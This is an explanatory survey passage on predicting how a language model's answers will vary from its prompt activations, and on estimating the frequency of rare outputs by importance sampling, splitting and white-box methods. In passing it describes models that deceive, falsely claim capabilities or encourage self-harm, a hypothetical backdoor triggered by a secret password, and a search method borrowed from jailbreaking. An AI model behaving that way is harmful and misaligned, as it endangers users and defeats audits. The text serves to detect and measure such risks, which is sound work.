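A predictor uses the prompt's activations to forecast the average activation over all the answer's tokens. Since answers vary from run to run, it can produce several forecasts, each representing one possible answer. For each property, a probe trained on the activations of real answers converts every forecast into a probability that the answer has that property. The average of these probabilities is the property's forecast frequency.

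In this invented example, the average activation has only two numbers, a₁ and a₂. The handler probe is 1/(1 + e^(−(4a₁ − 5))) and the comment probe is 1/(1 + e^(−(6a₂ − 3))).

| Forecast sample | a₁ | a₂ | Handler | Comment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.083 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.142 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.032 | 0.231 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.978 | 0.953 | 0.932 |
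| Average | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

The last column is the product of the two probabilities within each sample. It gives a forecast of 24% for answers with both structures. Multiplying the two overall frequencies would give only 9%, because that ignores the fact that the same kind of answer tends to have both.

Some predictors forecast only the average activation, which here is (0.8, 0.4). The comment probe still gives 35% when applied to this average, but the handler probe gives 14% instead of 26%. The average falls between two kinds of answer and resembles neither, so even a perfect forecast of it can lead to the wrong frequency.

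A single average over a whole answer can capture a lot about it. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained SAEs on the average activation over one turn of a conversation. A language model rated the resulting features as describing the turn's high-level characteristics more completely than the features of separate tokens did. Small structures are harder to capture this way, because a try-except clause that takes up 20 tokens of a 500-token answer contributes only 4% of the average.

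Researchers have forecast later activations before. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained a linear model to predict the final-layer activation at a later token from a single earlier activation, and converted the prediction into a word. Predicting an average over the whole answer is a different task because it doesn't require knowing which word comes where.

### Four predictors of the answer's activations

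He and Jiralerspong call their predictors context–answer metamodels and tested them mainly on Qwen3.5-9B, using activations from layer 18, each with 4,096 numbers. For training, they used 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and generated four answers to each at temperature 1.0. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer. The target for a prompt is either the mean of these averages across its answers or their whole distribution.

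They compared four predictors:

- Ridge regression, the same linear method that other researchers use for success rates, forecasts the mean.
- A neural network with 134 million parameters also forecasts the mean.
- The Gaussian predictor places a bell-shaped distribution around the neural network's forecast. Its shape is the same for every prompt, but it can be wider for some prompts than for others.
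- The flow predictor starts from a vector of random numbers and moves it in 32 small steps, in directions that a network computes from the prompt, until it resembles an answer's average activation. Each random start gives a different sample.

He and Jiralerspong measured the forecasts of the mean using R-squared, with all 4,096 numbers pooled. They tested the predictors on 3,000 new LMSYS prompts and on two collections not used in training: WeirdChat, which contains prompts that provoke strange or harmful behaviour, and IFEval, which contains instructions that a program can check.

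| Predictor | Activations used | LMSYS | WeirdChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | last prompt position | 0.784 | 0.610 | 0.500 |
| Neural network | last prompt position | 0.842 | 0.664 | 0.538 |
| Neural network | averages of 32 stretches of the prompt | 0.874 | 0.731 | 0.684 |
| Neural network | every prompt position | 0.881 | 0.759 | 0.718 |
| Flow | averages of 32 stretches of the prompt | 0.852 | 0.729 | 0.671 |

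The main experiments use the 32 stretches. The second and third rows show that the neural network did better when it used the rest of the prompt in addition to the last position, with the largest gain on IFEval. This matters for other methods too, because many probes use only the last prompt position. Perhaps that position carries too little detail about instructions that appear earlier. Ridge regression did not benefit from the 32 stretches, so a developer who wants a linear predictor can use the last position alone.

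The neural network's forecasts were specific enough to identify most IFEval prompts. He and Jiralerspong compared each forecast with the real mean activations for all 541 prompts, and the closest match was the right prompt 94.6% of the time. On WeirdChat's 2,660 prompts the figure was 53.1%, although R-squared was higher there. WeirdChat has many groups of similar prompts, so the wrong matches may often have been close variants of the right prompt.

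More runs per prompt made little difference to the forecasts of the mean. With 100,000 training prompts, increasing the runs per prompt from two to sixteen raised the neural network's R-squared from 0.847 to 0.870.

*Affine anticipation*, an earlier preprint by Jiralerspong, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), describes answer representations in its subtitle as "largely linearly predictable from context". According to He and Jiralerspong, it fitted linear and nonlinear maps on 500,000 prompts with one answer each. Their newer results support the subtitle's claim for ordinary conversations, where ridge regression explains 78% of the variation, but on IFEval it explains only half. The newer study generated several answers per prompt because one is too few to check how much the answers vary.

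### Scoring a forecast of the spread

R-squared can't tell whether a predictor has the right spread, because it uses only the mean. He and Jiralerspong therefore also use the energy score, in which lower is better:

energy score = E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

X and X′ are two independent samples from the forecast, Y is the activation from a real run, and ‖·‖ is the distance between two vectors. Each distance is also divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. The first term penalises forecasts that are far from the real activation. The second gives credit for spread, so that a predictor isn't rewarded for always predicting the middle of the distribution.

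Suppose half of the answers to a prompt have a value of 0 and half have a value of 1.

| Forecast | Distance to real answers | Half the distance between samples | Energy score | Forecast variance ÷ real variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| −0.21 or 1.21, equally likely | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2 |
| −0.5 or 1.5, equally likely | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 |

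All four forecasts have the right mean, but the one with the right spread scores best. When the only possible values are 0 and 1, the energy score equals the squared error. For example, if the forecast probability of 1 is q and the outcome is 1, the score is (1 − q) − q(1 − q) = (1 − q)².

The forecasts in the main experiment were too spread out, with an average variance about 1.3 to 2 times the observed variance. The Gaussian's variance was larger than the flow's. This would matter most for uncommon properties. Suppose an answer has a property only when its activation lies at least two standard deviations above the mean in some direction. A bell-curve forecast with the correct mean and variance would give the property a frequency of 2.3%. With 1.3 times the correct variance, the forecast frequency would be 4.0%, and with twice the variance, it would be 7.9%. A developer could reduce the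 spread by a constant factor found on validation prompts, but the right factor might differ between directions.

The predictors were better at identifying which prompts would have varied answers. With 200,000 or more training prompts, He and Jiralerspong's selection procedure chose a Gaussian whose width depended on the prompt. At 200,000, the Spearman correlation between its forecast variance and the observed variance was 0.815. In a separate experiment with eight runs per prompt, the Gaussian reached a correlation of 0.825 with only 100,000 prompts, compared with 0.756 for the flow. The flow's average forecast variance was 1.14 times the observed value, closer than the Gaussian's 1.52 times. A developer could rank prompts by forecast variance to decide which need many real runs and which need only a few.

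This did not hold for Gemma-4-12B. In an experiment that also tried forecasting one model's answers from another model's activations, the neural network's R-squared for Gemma was 0.846, nearly as high as for Qwen. But the Gaussian's correlation for variance was 0.01 and the flow's was 0.37, and both predicted more than twice the observed variance. The Gaussian failed partly because the selection procedure chose a version with the same width for every prompt, which can't rank prompts by variance. The flow had no such restriction and still did poorly. He and Jiralerspong leave the cause open.

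### From activations to behaviour

The test that comes closest to forecasting output frequencies uses *WeirdChat*, in which Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for prompts that make open-weight models behave unexpectedly. They found over 1,300 patterns, from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an ethical dilemma in Russian. Some behaviours appear in about 1% of a model's responses and others appear consistently.

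He and Jiralerspong generated four answers from Qwen3.5-9B to each of the 2,660 prompts and had another language model, GPT-6 Luna, label all 10,640 answers. They retrained their predictors on the LMSYS prompts and 1,596 WeirdChat prompts, keeping 532 for validation and 532 for the test. They trained probes to recognise each group of behaviours from the activations of real answers, then applied them to the forecast activations. For the Gaussian and the flow, they averaged the probabilities over 1,024 samples per prompt.

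The main comparison was with direct probes, which predict the behaviour from the prompt's activations without forecasting the answer's. In every group, at least one of the four forecasts had a higher AUROC than the direct probe, though some of the gains were small. The best forecast changed from group to group:

| Behaviours | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Any target behaviour | Gaussian |
| Safety failures | Flow |
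| Self-harm or eating disorders | Neural network |
| Deception or false claims of capability | Ridge |

Picking the best of four forecasts after seeing the test results gives the two-step method an advantage. A developer would have to choose a predictor in advance, and this table is little help in choosing one. Forecasting a distribution was not consistently better than forecasting the mean. In principle it should help when a prompt leads to two very different kinds of answer, as in the worked example, but excess spread in the forecasts could cancel some of that benefit.

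The predictor computes its forecast of the answer's activations from the prompt's activations, so the forecast can't contain information that the prompt's activations lack. If the two-step method really does better, it is probably because of its training data. A direct probe needs labels, and only the WeirdChat answers had them. The predictors also trained on two million unlabelled answers to LMSYS prompts, so they could learn how prompts relate to answers in general before any probe had to recognise a particular behaviour. The method would therefore be most useful to an evaluator with many stored answers and few labels.

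The test doesn't establish that the forecast frequencies are accurate, because AUROC ignores calibration and four runs per prompt are too few to measure most frequencies.

A high R-squared for activations doesn't show that a predictor can forecast a particular structure either. Suppose an activation has two directions, one for the topic of the answer, with a variance of 99, and one for exception handlers, with a variance of 1. A predictor that forecasts the topic perfectly but gives every prompt the same forecast for handlers would have an R-squared of 0.99. Conversely, a predictor with a low overall R-squared could be excellent in the one direction a developer cares about. An R-squared of 0.874 therefore shows that the predictor captures most of the variation between answers, but not whether that includes any given structure, so forecasts of each new property need to be checked separately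 against counted runs.

### Spread in numerical answers

When the answer is a number, a predictor can forecast the spread of answers directly, without activations as an intermediate step. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B a series of numbers to continue. This model writes each digit as a separate token, so even the number's size isn't settled until it has written several tokens.

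They drew 100 continuations for each series and trained small neural networks to predict the distribution from the activations at the last prompt position. One part of each network predicts the order of magnitude, such as tens or thousands, and another predicts the value within it. Without this division, the largest numbers would dominate the training.

To forecast the spread, they predicted seven quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is the value that 90% of the sampled answers fall below. For a quantile τ, a forecast q and a sampled answer y, the penalty is

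max(τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y)).

With τ = 0.9, each unit by which the answer exceeds the forecast adds 0.9 to the loss, and each unit by which it falls short adds 0.1. The average loss is lowest when 10% of answers lie above the forecast and 90% below, so the best forecast is the 0.9 quantile. The range between the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles should contain 90% of the model's answers.

On artificial series like those used in training, these ranges contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the answers, close to the intended 90%, so they were well calibrated. Piskorz and colleagues then used about 45,000 real series from 31 datasets, such as records of births and airline passengers. The ranges contained 88.5% of answers when the predictor had trained on other series from the same datasets, 82.1% when the test datasets were new, and 67.7% when it had trained only on artificial series.

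Piskorz and colleagues report that their predictor of the mean was as accurate as averaging 20 to 25 sampled answers. They measured accuracy against the true next number in the series, which the language model itself predicts imperfectly. Measured against the model's own average answer, the predictor had a mean squared error of 0.006. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, averaging only three or four samples would do as well.

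The predictor did worse on the model's temperature-zero answer, with a squared error of 0.015, perhaps because choosing the most likely digit at each step can produce a number far from the middle of the distribution. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggested the opposite pattern for correct answers.

### Spread in meaning

Most answers are text, and two answers can differ in wording but agree in content. Semantic entropy measures how much the content varies. Researchers sample several answers to a question, group those that mean the same thing, and compute

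H = −Σ p ln p,

where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If seven give one meaning, two another and one a third, H is 0.80, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. High values suggest that the model is guessing.

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained linear probes to predict whether this value would be high or low. They labelled each question by sampling ten answers, so they didn't need to know the correct one. Probes at the end of a generated answer had AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Probes at the last prompt position, before the model had written anything, did only slightly worse.

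Some of this success came from recognising the type of question. One of the four collections, on biomedicine, has many yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings. Kossen and colleagues believe that for Llama-2-7B, identifying these questions was enough to produce a high score. To test whether the probes followed the model's actual uncertainty, they also added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's predictions fell too, although it had never trained on questions with such passages. This is good evidence that the probe responds to more than the question's wording. But the probe used activations from the end of an answer, so the result doesn't show that a forecast from the prompt alone would respond as well.

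Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning, but not what those answers are. A prompt that gets the correct answer seven times in ten has the same semantic entropy as one that gets the same wrong answer seven times in ten, provided the remaining answers divide in the same way. A developer who wants to predict the success rate therefore needs a separate forecast.

The spread of answers also depends on the model's training. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared a base model with its instruction-trained version on open prompts such as "Think of a food". The instruction-trained model's answers were concentrated on fewer topics in every subject area, and the paper presents evidence that this model commits to a topic before writing its first token. A forecast made for a base model may therefore be far too wide for its instruction-trained version.

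The distribution of outcomes also changes as the model writes. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) resampled continuations from different points in a chain of reasoning to see which final answers resulted. They then used linear probes to predict the distribution of those answers.

Sampling has also become more efficient, which reduces the computation a probe can save. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian method to estimate semantic entropy and needs 41% fewer generated answers, on average, for the same performance. Unlike a probe, the method doesn't need access to activations or a collection of past runs for training.

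## Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Most of the probes described so far were trained on runs that contained the property they predict. Some outputs are too rare to appear in any practical number of runs, but an evaluator may still need to know whether to expect them once in a million requests or once in a billion. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs in which the output never appears.

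Wu and Hilton estimate the probability of outputs too rare to sample, measured over a distribution of inputs, with the model always picking its top token. They call this low probability estimation, and later work uses their study as its benchmark.

The simplest case is an output of a single token. For example, the inputs might be random strings of Spanish word pieces. For each string, the model computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary, and outputs the token with the highest logit. The task is to estimate how often the model outputs one particular token, when it does so for fewer than one in 100,000 strings.

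### Recombining activations

The model computes the logits by multiplying its final activation, a vector of 512 numbers, by a fixed matrix. The target token therefore wins whenever the activation lands in a certain region, and the question becomes how often a random input puts it there. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), one of Wu and Hilton's methods, estimates this from activations that may all lie outside the region:

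1. Draw n inputs, pass them through the model and collect the final activations.
2. Whiten the activations, which means shifting and rescaling them so that every direction has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.
3. Choose a direction, and split each whitened activation into a part a along that direction and a remainder b.
4. Combine every a with every b. This gives n² synthetic activations, most of which no real input produced.
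5. Report the share of synthetic activations for which the target token has the highest logit.

With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion synthetic activations. For any given b, the values of a that produce the target token form a single interval, so a computer can sort the a's once and count how many fall within each interval instead of checking every activation.

In this invented example, a and b are single numbers, and the target token wins when a + b is more than 3. Eight inputs give these whitened activations:

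(2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2), (0, −2), (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0).

None of the eight samples produces the token, so ordinary sampling estimates its probability as zero. QLD pairs each of the eight a's with each of the eight b's. Of the 64 pairs, only (2, 2) produces the token, so the estimate is 1/64, or about 1.6%.

This is correct if a and b are independent. Whitening only makes them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. In each row below, a and b are each 2 with probability 1/8, −2 with probability 1/8 and 0 otherwise, and the correlation between them is zero.

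| How a and b are related | True probability | QLD's estimate with many inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Never both non-zero | 0 | 1.6% |
| Always non-zero together, with independent signs | 6.3% | 1.6% |

More inputs would not help in the last two rows, because recombination destroys the relationship that determines the answer. Wu and Hilton saw signs of this when they gave QLD many more samples. Its accuracy improved, then levelled off below that of the methods that search for inputs.

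The number of samples QLD needs also depends on the choice of direction. Suppose a and b follow independent bell curves and the token has a probability of one in 100 million. If the outcome depends only on a, recombining gains nothing, and QLD needs about 100 million samples. It needs about 10,000 if a and b matter equally, and about 28,000 if b has twice the weight of a. In the real models, a covers one dimension and b covers the other 511, so b would have nearly all the influence for most directions. Wu and Hilton use the direction of the shortest whitened activation that produces the target token. If whitened activations followed a bell curve, this would be the most likely of all the activations that produce the token.

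### A bell curve and a search for inputs

As a simple baseline, Wu and Hilton measured the gap between the target token's logit and the highest logit on each sampled input, and treated the gaps as a bell curve. If the gap averages −10 with a standard deviation of 2, the token needs a gap five standard deviations above average, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. (The version they tested has a similar formula, with four parameters fitted to known probabilities.)

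Importance sampling takes a different approach and looks for inputs that trigger the token. It draws inputs from an altered distribution in which they are more common, then reduces the weight of each hit to compensate:

probability = average of [1 if the token wins, otherwise 0] × (original probability of the input) / (altered probability of the input).

For example, suppose the token ranks first only when the string ends in a particular word, which normally happens once in a million strings. If the altered distribution puts that word last half the time, half of the sampled strings count as 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002 each, and the rest count as zero. The average over all samples is 0.000001, the correct probability.

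Wu and Hilton tested two ways of altering the distribution. The token-by-token method uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position raises the target's logit, then makes the helpful tokens more common. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss a condition such as "the last two tokens are the same". The random-walk method changes one token at a time and tends to move towards strings that give the target a high logit, so it can find combinations of tokens. Wu and Hilton adapted it from a technique for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training.

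### The benchmark and its ranking

The test used small transformers with one, two and four layers. The eight input distributions included hexadecimal strings, Python tokens that end in a colon, English words, and capital letters after "He screamed:". All eight draw each token independently. Wu and Hilton ran every model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution to find the true frequencies. They selected up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

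Each method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁷ would have less than a 1% chance of appearing even once in that many ordinary samples.

To score an estimate q of a true probability p, they used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

which is a proper score and depends only on the ratio of the two. An estimate ten times too high loses 1.40 and one ten times too low loses 6.70. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so they first passed every method's estimates through a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. The table gives the average loss, where lower is better.

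| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling did best, QLD came next, and the bell curve barely beat giving every token the same probability. Even the best methods were imprecise. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about 11 times too high or nearly 4 times too low.

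QLD's advantage over the constant shrank from 32% with one layer to 18% with four, which is discouraging for its use on large models. The token-by-token method also got worse as models grew. The random walk did not get worse, perhaps because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

The comparison is a little unfair to QLD, which can use the same 65,536 activations for every target token in a distribution. Importance sampling has to search again for each token, so with 256 target tokens it would need about 256 times as many model calls.

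Importance sampling also depends on finding inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular string, so importance sampling would return zero, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Similarly, a model could in principle behave harmfully only when the input contains a secret password. An estimate based on the model's internal structure might give a reasonable probability for that behaviour without finding the password.

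### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu use multilevel splitting, which avoids QLD's recombination and turns one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. They start with 2,000 activations from real inputs and score each by the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, so a score above zero means the target is the model's top token. They keep the 40% with the highest scores, set the threshold at the lowest score kept, and copy the kept activations until there are 2,000 again. Each copy takes 900 small random steps, and any step that would bring its score below the threshold is rejected. This repeats until the threshold reaches zero.

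The estimate is the product of the shares that survived each round. If 40% survive each round, estimating a probability of one in a million takes about 15 rounds, since 0.4¹⁵ is about 0.000001.

The random steps must stay among activations that the inputs could plausibly produce. By default, Parulekar and Liu define what is plausible using a distribution with more extreme values than a bell curve. In a check on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal inputs, the estimates were at least a thousand times too low for 11 tokens with a bell curve, but for only one with the default. The default still treats the whitened coordinates as independent, so the method still partly relies on QLD's assumption. With a version in which coordinates tend to be extreme together, none of the estimates was too low by that much.

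### The price of an underestimate

Parulekar and Liu object to fitting a curve to the true probabilities before scoring, because an evaluator who knew them wouldn't need an estimate. They propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from p to q.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily it penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, it penalizes both about equally. At α = 2 with ε = 0, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. This table shows the losses for a true probability of 10⁻⁷, using the paper's values of ε.

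| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 2.96 | 1.40 |
| Ten times too low | 2.96 | 6.70 |
| Zero | 334 | 303,000 |

They then scored all the methods on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, after fixing a bug in the public code for QLD. The figures are average losses for the models with one, two and four layers.

| Method | α = 1.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |
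| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,020, 857 |
| Importance sampling, token by token | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

Importance sampling fell from first place to last because it often found no triggering input and returned zero. The fitted curve in the original study had replaced those zeros with a more reasonable number. Its score here depends on ε, which sets the penalty for returning zero, but a method that often returns zero is clearly a poor choice for an evaluator who wants a warning.

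The choice between the other two methods depends on how much underestimates matter. Multilevel splitting had less bias and did better at α = 1.5, although the two nearly tied on the two-layer model. QLD tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which helped it at α = 2. For an audit of catastrophic behaviour, an evaluator might prefer QLD and accept the false alarms. If false alarms are a serious problem, splitting may be the better choice, but it takes 300 to 400 times as long per target.

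The true probabilities in the benchmark are uncertain too. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the standard error of its measured frequency is nearly half the frequency itself. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer consistently beat QLD at α = 1.5. For tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times, QLD did better than splitting on the two-layer and four-layer models. Splitting's advantage seems to be limited to the rarest outputs.

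### Estimates without any inputs

All these methods pass thousands of inputs through the model. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their study, has since tried to estimate a network's outputs from its weights alone. Its 2025 research plan, *Competing with sampling*, uses an example to explain why this could work. In the example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but someone who knew about these conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million inputs in total.

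The centre conjectures that some method, given a short enough explanation of a network's structure, can always use it to match the accuracy of random sampling for the same amount of computing. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for a very simple case. (This is Wilson Wu; Gabriel Wu wrote the earlier study with Hilton.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a basic neural network in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to every entry of the result. Here the weights are random rather than learned, and the inputs follow a bell curve.

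The method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It describes the distribution at each layer by its cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the means, variances and covariances. Later cumulants describe departures from a bell curve.

The mean and variance alone can give a poor estimate of how likely a rare output is. In a small example, two units each receive an independent input from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and replace negative values with zero. Each unit's output then has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A third unit subtracts one output from the other, so its value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.68. If that value were normally distributed, it would exceed 3 with probability 0.00014. The true probability is 0.00082, nearly six times higher, because extreme values are more common than in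 a normal distribution.

Wu and colleagues estimated the probabilities of rare outputs from networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, using cumulants up to the third order. This took about as much compute as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. Sampling that many inputs would be nearly useless for estimating probabilities much below 1 in 5,695, but their method had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that. It beat all the alternatives they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695, or about 2 in 100 million.

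The method doesn't yet work for trained networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a summary of the paper, says that training can make specific higher-order cumulants important, and that the algorithm would need some form of advice about which to track. Depth is also a problem, as the most detailed version did worse than sampling at estimating average outputs with eight hidden layers. In another of the center's 2026 posts, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher describes the hope of recording structure as it forms during training, but says the team doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind. Handling real user inputs, which don't come from a known formula, is also unsolved.

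The Alignment Research Center has since opened a public contest to improve its algorithms, which still uses random networks. The prize pool for the later rounds is at least $100,000, according to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study large commercial models without using activations. They start with how often each prompt produces a given output, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability to expect when users send far more prompts than the developer tested.

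They found that the highest frequencies grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases. If p is the frequency that only one prompt in n exceeds, then −ln p tends to fall by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is one half, and a developer has measured the first two rows with 1,000 prompts.

| Prompts at or above this level | −ln p | Output frequency p |
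|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 0.0000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 0.018 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.14 |

None of the 1,000 prompts is likely to produce the behaviour in a single run, but the worst of 100,000 is forecast to produce it about one time in seven. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest frequencies instead of two points.

In their main test, they forecast the probability that Claude models would write specific harmful statements about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Its average error was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a baseline that fitted a distribution to all the prompts. The forecast underestimated the risk in 34% of cases,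 and the baseline in 72%.

They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a whole deployment shows the behaviour. That chance can be high even if no single prompt is likely to produce it. For example, if each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance, the overall chance is 63%.

This approach is practical partly because the main test used fixed statements, and the model can compute the probability of each in one pass. For behaviour that can take many forms, Jones and colleagues had to generate at least 100 answers for each of 10,000 prompts. Their forecasts were still fairly accurate, with an average error of 0.17 for the highest frequency.

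Replacing those million answers with forecasts from a probe would probably bias the line, because it depends only on the ten highest values, and the ten highest of many noisy forecasts will tend to be too high. The probe would need to be most accurate for the prompts that are least common in its training data.

The extrapolation also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, an assumption that attackers who adapt to the model would violate. Jones and colleagues checked the extrapolation only up to deployments about a thousand times larger than the test set, because a check at real scale would require generating answers to millions or billions of prompts.

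### From one token to a long answer

An evaluator can't yet use QLD or multilevel splitting to forecast a rare structure in a long answer. Both methods require knowing exactly which activations produce the target, which the model's last matrix determines when the target is a single token. Nobody knows which activations lead to an answer containing an exception handler, because that depends on hundreds of later tokens. A probe could identify these activations approximately, but for a rare structure its false positives would outnumber the real cases, as a judge model's do.

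The inputs in the benchmark are also much simpler than real prompts, whose words depend on one another. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to generate the inputs. They also point out that the target can be more complex than it first appears. For example, "the model writes buggy code" can be defined precisely by having GPT-4 judge the code, but an estimate of how often it happens would still have to cover the whole process of writing the code.

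Two recent methods do handle complete answers, according to Parulekar and Liu. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a fixed prompt leads to a harmful answer. They alter the model's activations to make such answers more common, generate answers from the altered model, and reweight them as in importance sampling, which takes far fewer answers than ordinary sampling. Dorman and colleagues (2026) use a random walk through complete answers that favours the rare ones. Both methods make rare events easier to measure, but they still have to generate answers, so they don't forecast those events from the prompt.

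## Do the predictors read the model or only the prompt?

A successful forecast has two possible explanations. The activations may encode the model's tendency to answer in a certain way, in which case the forecast for the same prompt would change for a model with different tendencies. Or they may encode only the prompt's content, and the predictor has learned which wordings are associated with which outcomes. A high correlation on new prompts from the same source is compatible with both explanations.

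It is hard to separate what a predictor learns about the model from what it learns about the prompt. Random sampling hasn't started at the end of the prompt, so the prompt and the model's weights completely determine the activations there. The practical question is whether those activations reveal something about this particular model that a predictor couldn't learn from the prompt's text and the same past runs.

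The difference matters when the model changes. Suppose a probe forecasts exception handlers in 70% of answers whenever the prompt mentions errors, and the developer then retrains the model to write handlers only on explicit request. The probe will keep forecasting 70% if it relies on mentions of errors, but its forecast might fall if it relies on the model's tendency to write handlers. Even then, retraining also shifts the activations, so the probe's weights may no longer fit them. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes for four versions of Qwen2.5-7B with different amounts and kinds of training, and the probes' AUROCs on MATH ranged from 0.74 to 0.85. But each version had its own probe, so this doesn't show whether an old probe would still work after retraining.

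A predictor that has learned to rely on the word "exception" will miss a request for error handling that is worded differently, such as "make sure bad input doesn't crash it".

A developer choosing among five instructions for one fixed model may not need to know whether a predictor reads the model or only the prompt. If the model writes more handlers when the request for them is clearer, a forecast based only on the clarity of the request will rank the instructions correctly.

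### Forecasts from the words alone

On the AMC problems, Lugoloobi and colleagues' success-rate probes had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 for both Qwen2.5-Math models. A linear predictor using only word frequencies reached 0.47, and one using only word count reached 0.27. The activations clearly helped, but word frequencies alone gave a moderately good forecast.

The gap was much smaller on coding problems from LiveCodeBench. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether at least one of five programs would be correct.

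| Model | Probe | Word frequencies | Number of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

For the DeepSeek model, word frequencies did slightly better than the activations, but the gap of 0.02 is within sampling error for 341 test problems. LiveCodeBench collects problems from several contest websites, and each site's writing style may be a clue to how hard its problems are. Word frequencies also beat the probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, by 0.840 to 0.765, but the model solved only three of the 30 problems. That leaves 81 pairs of a solved and an unsolved problem, and word frequencies ranked only six more of them correctly than the probe did.

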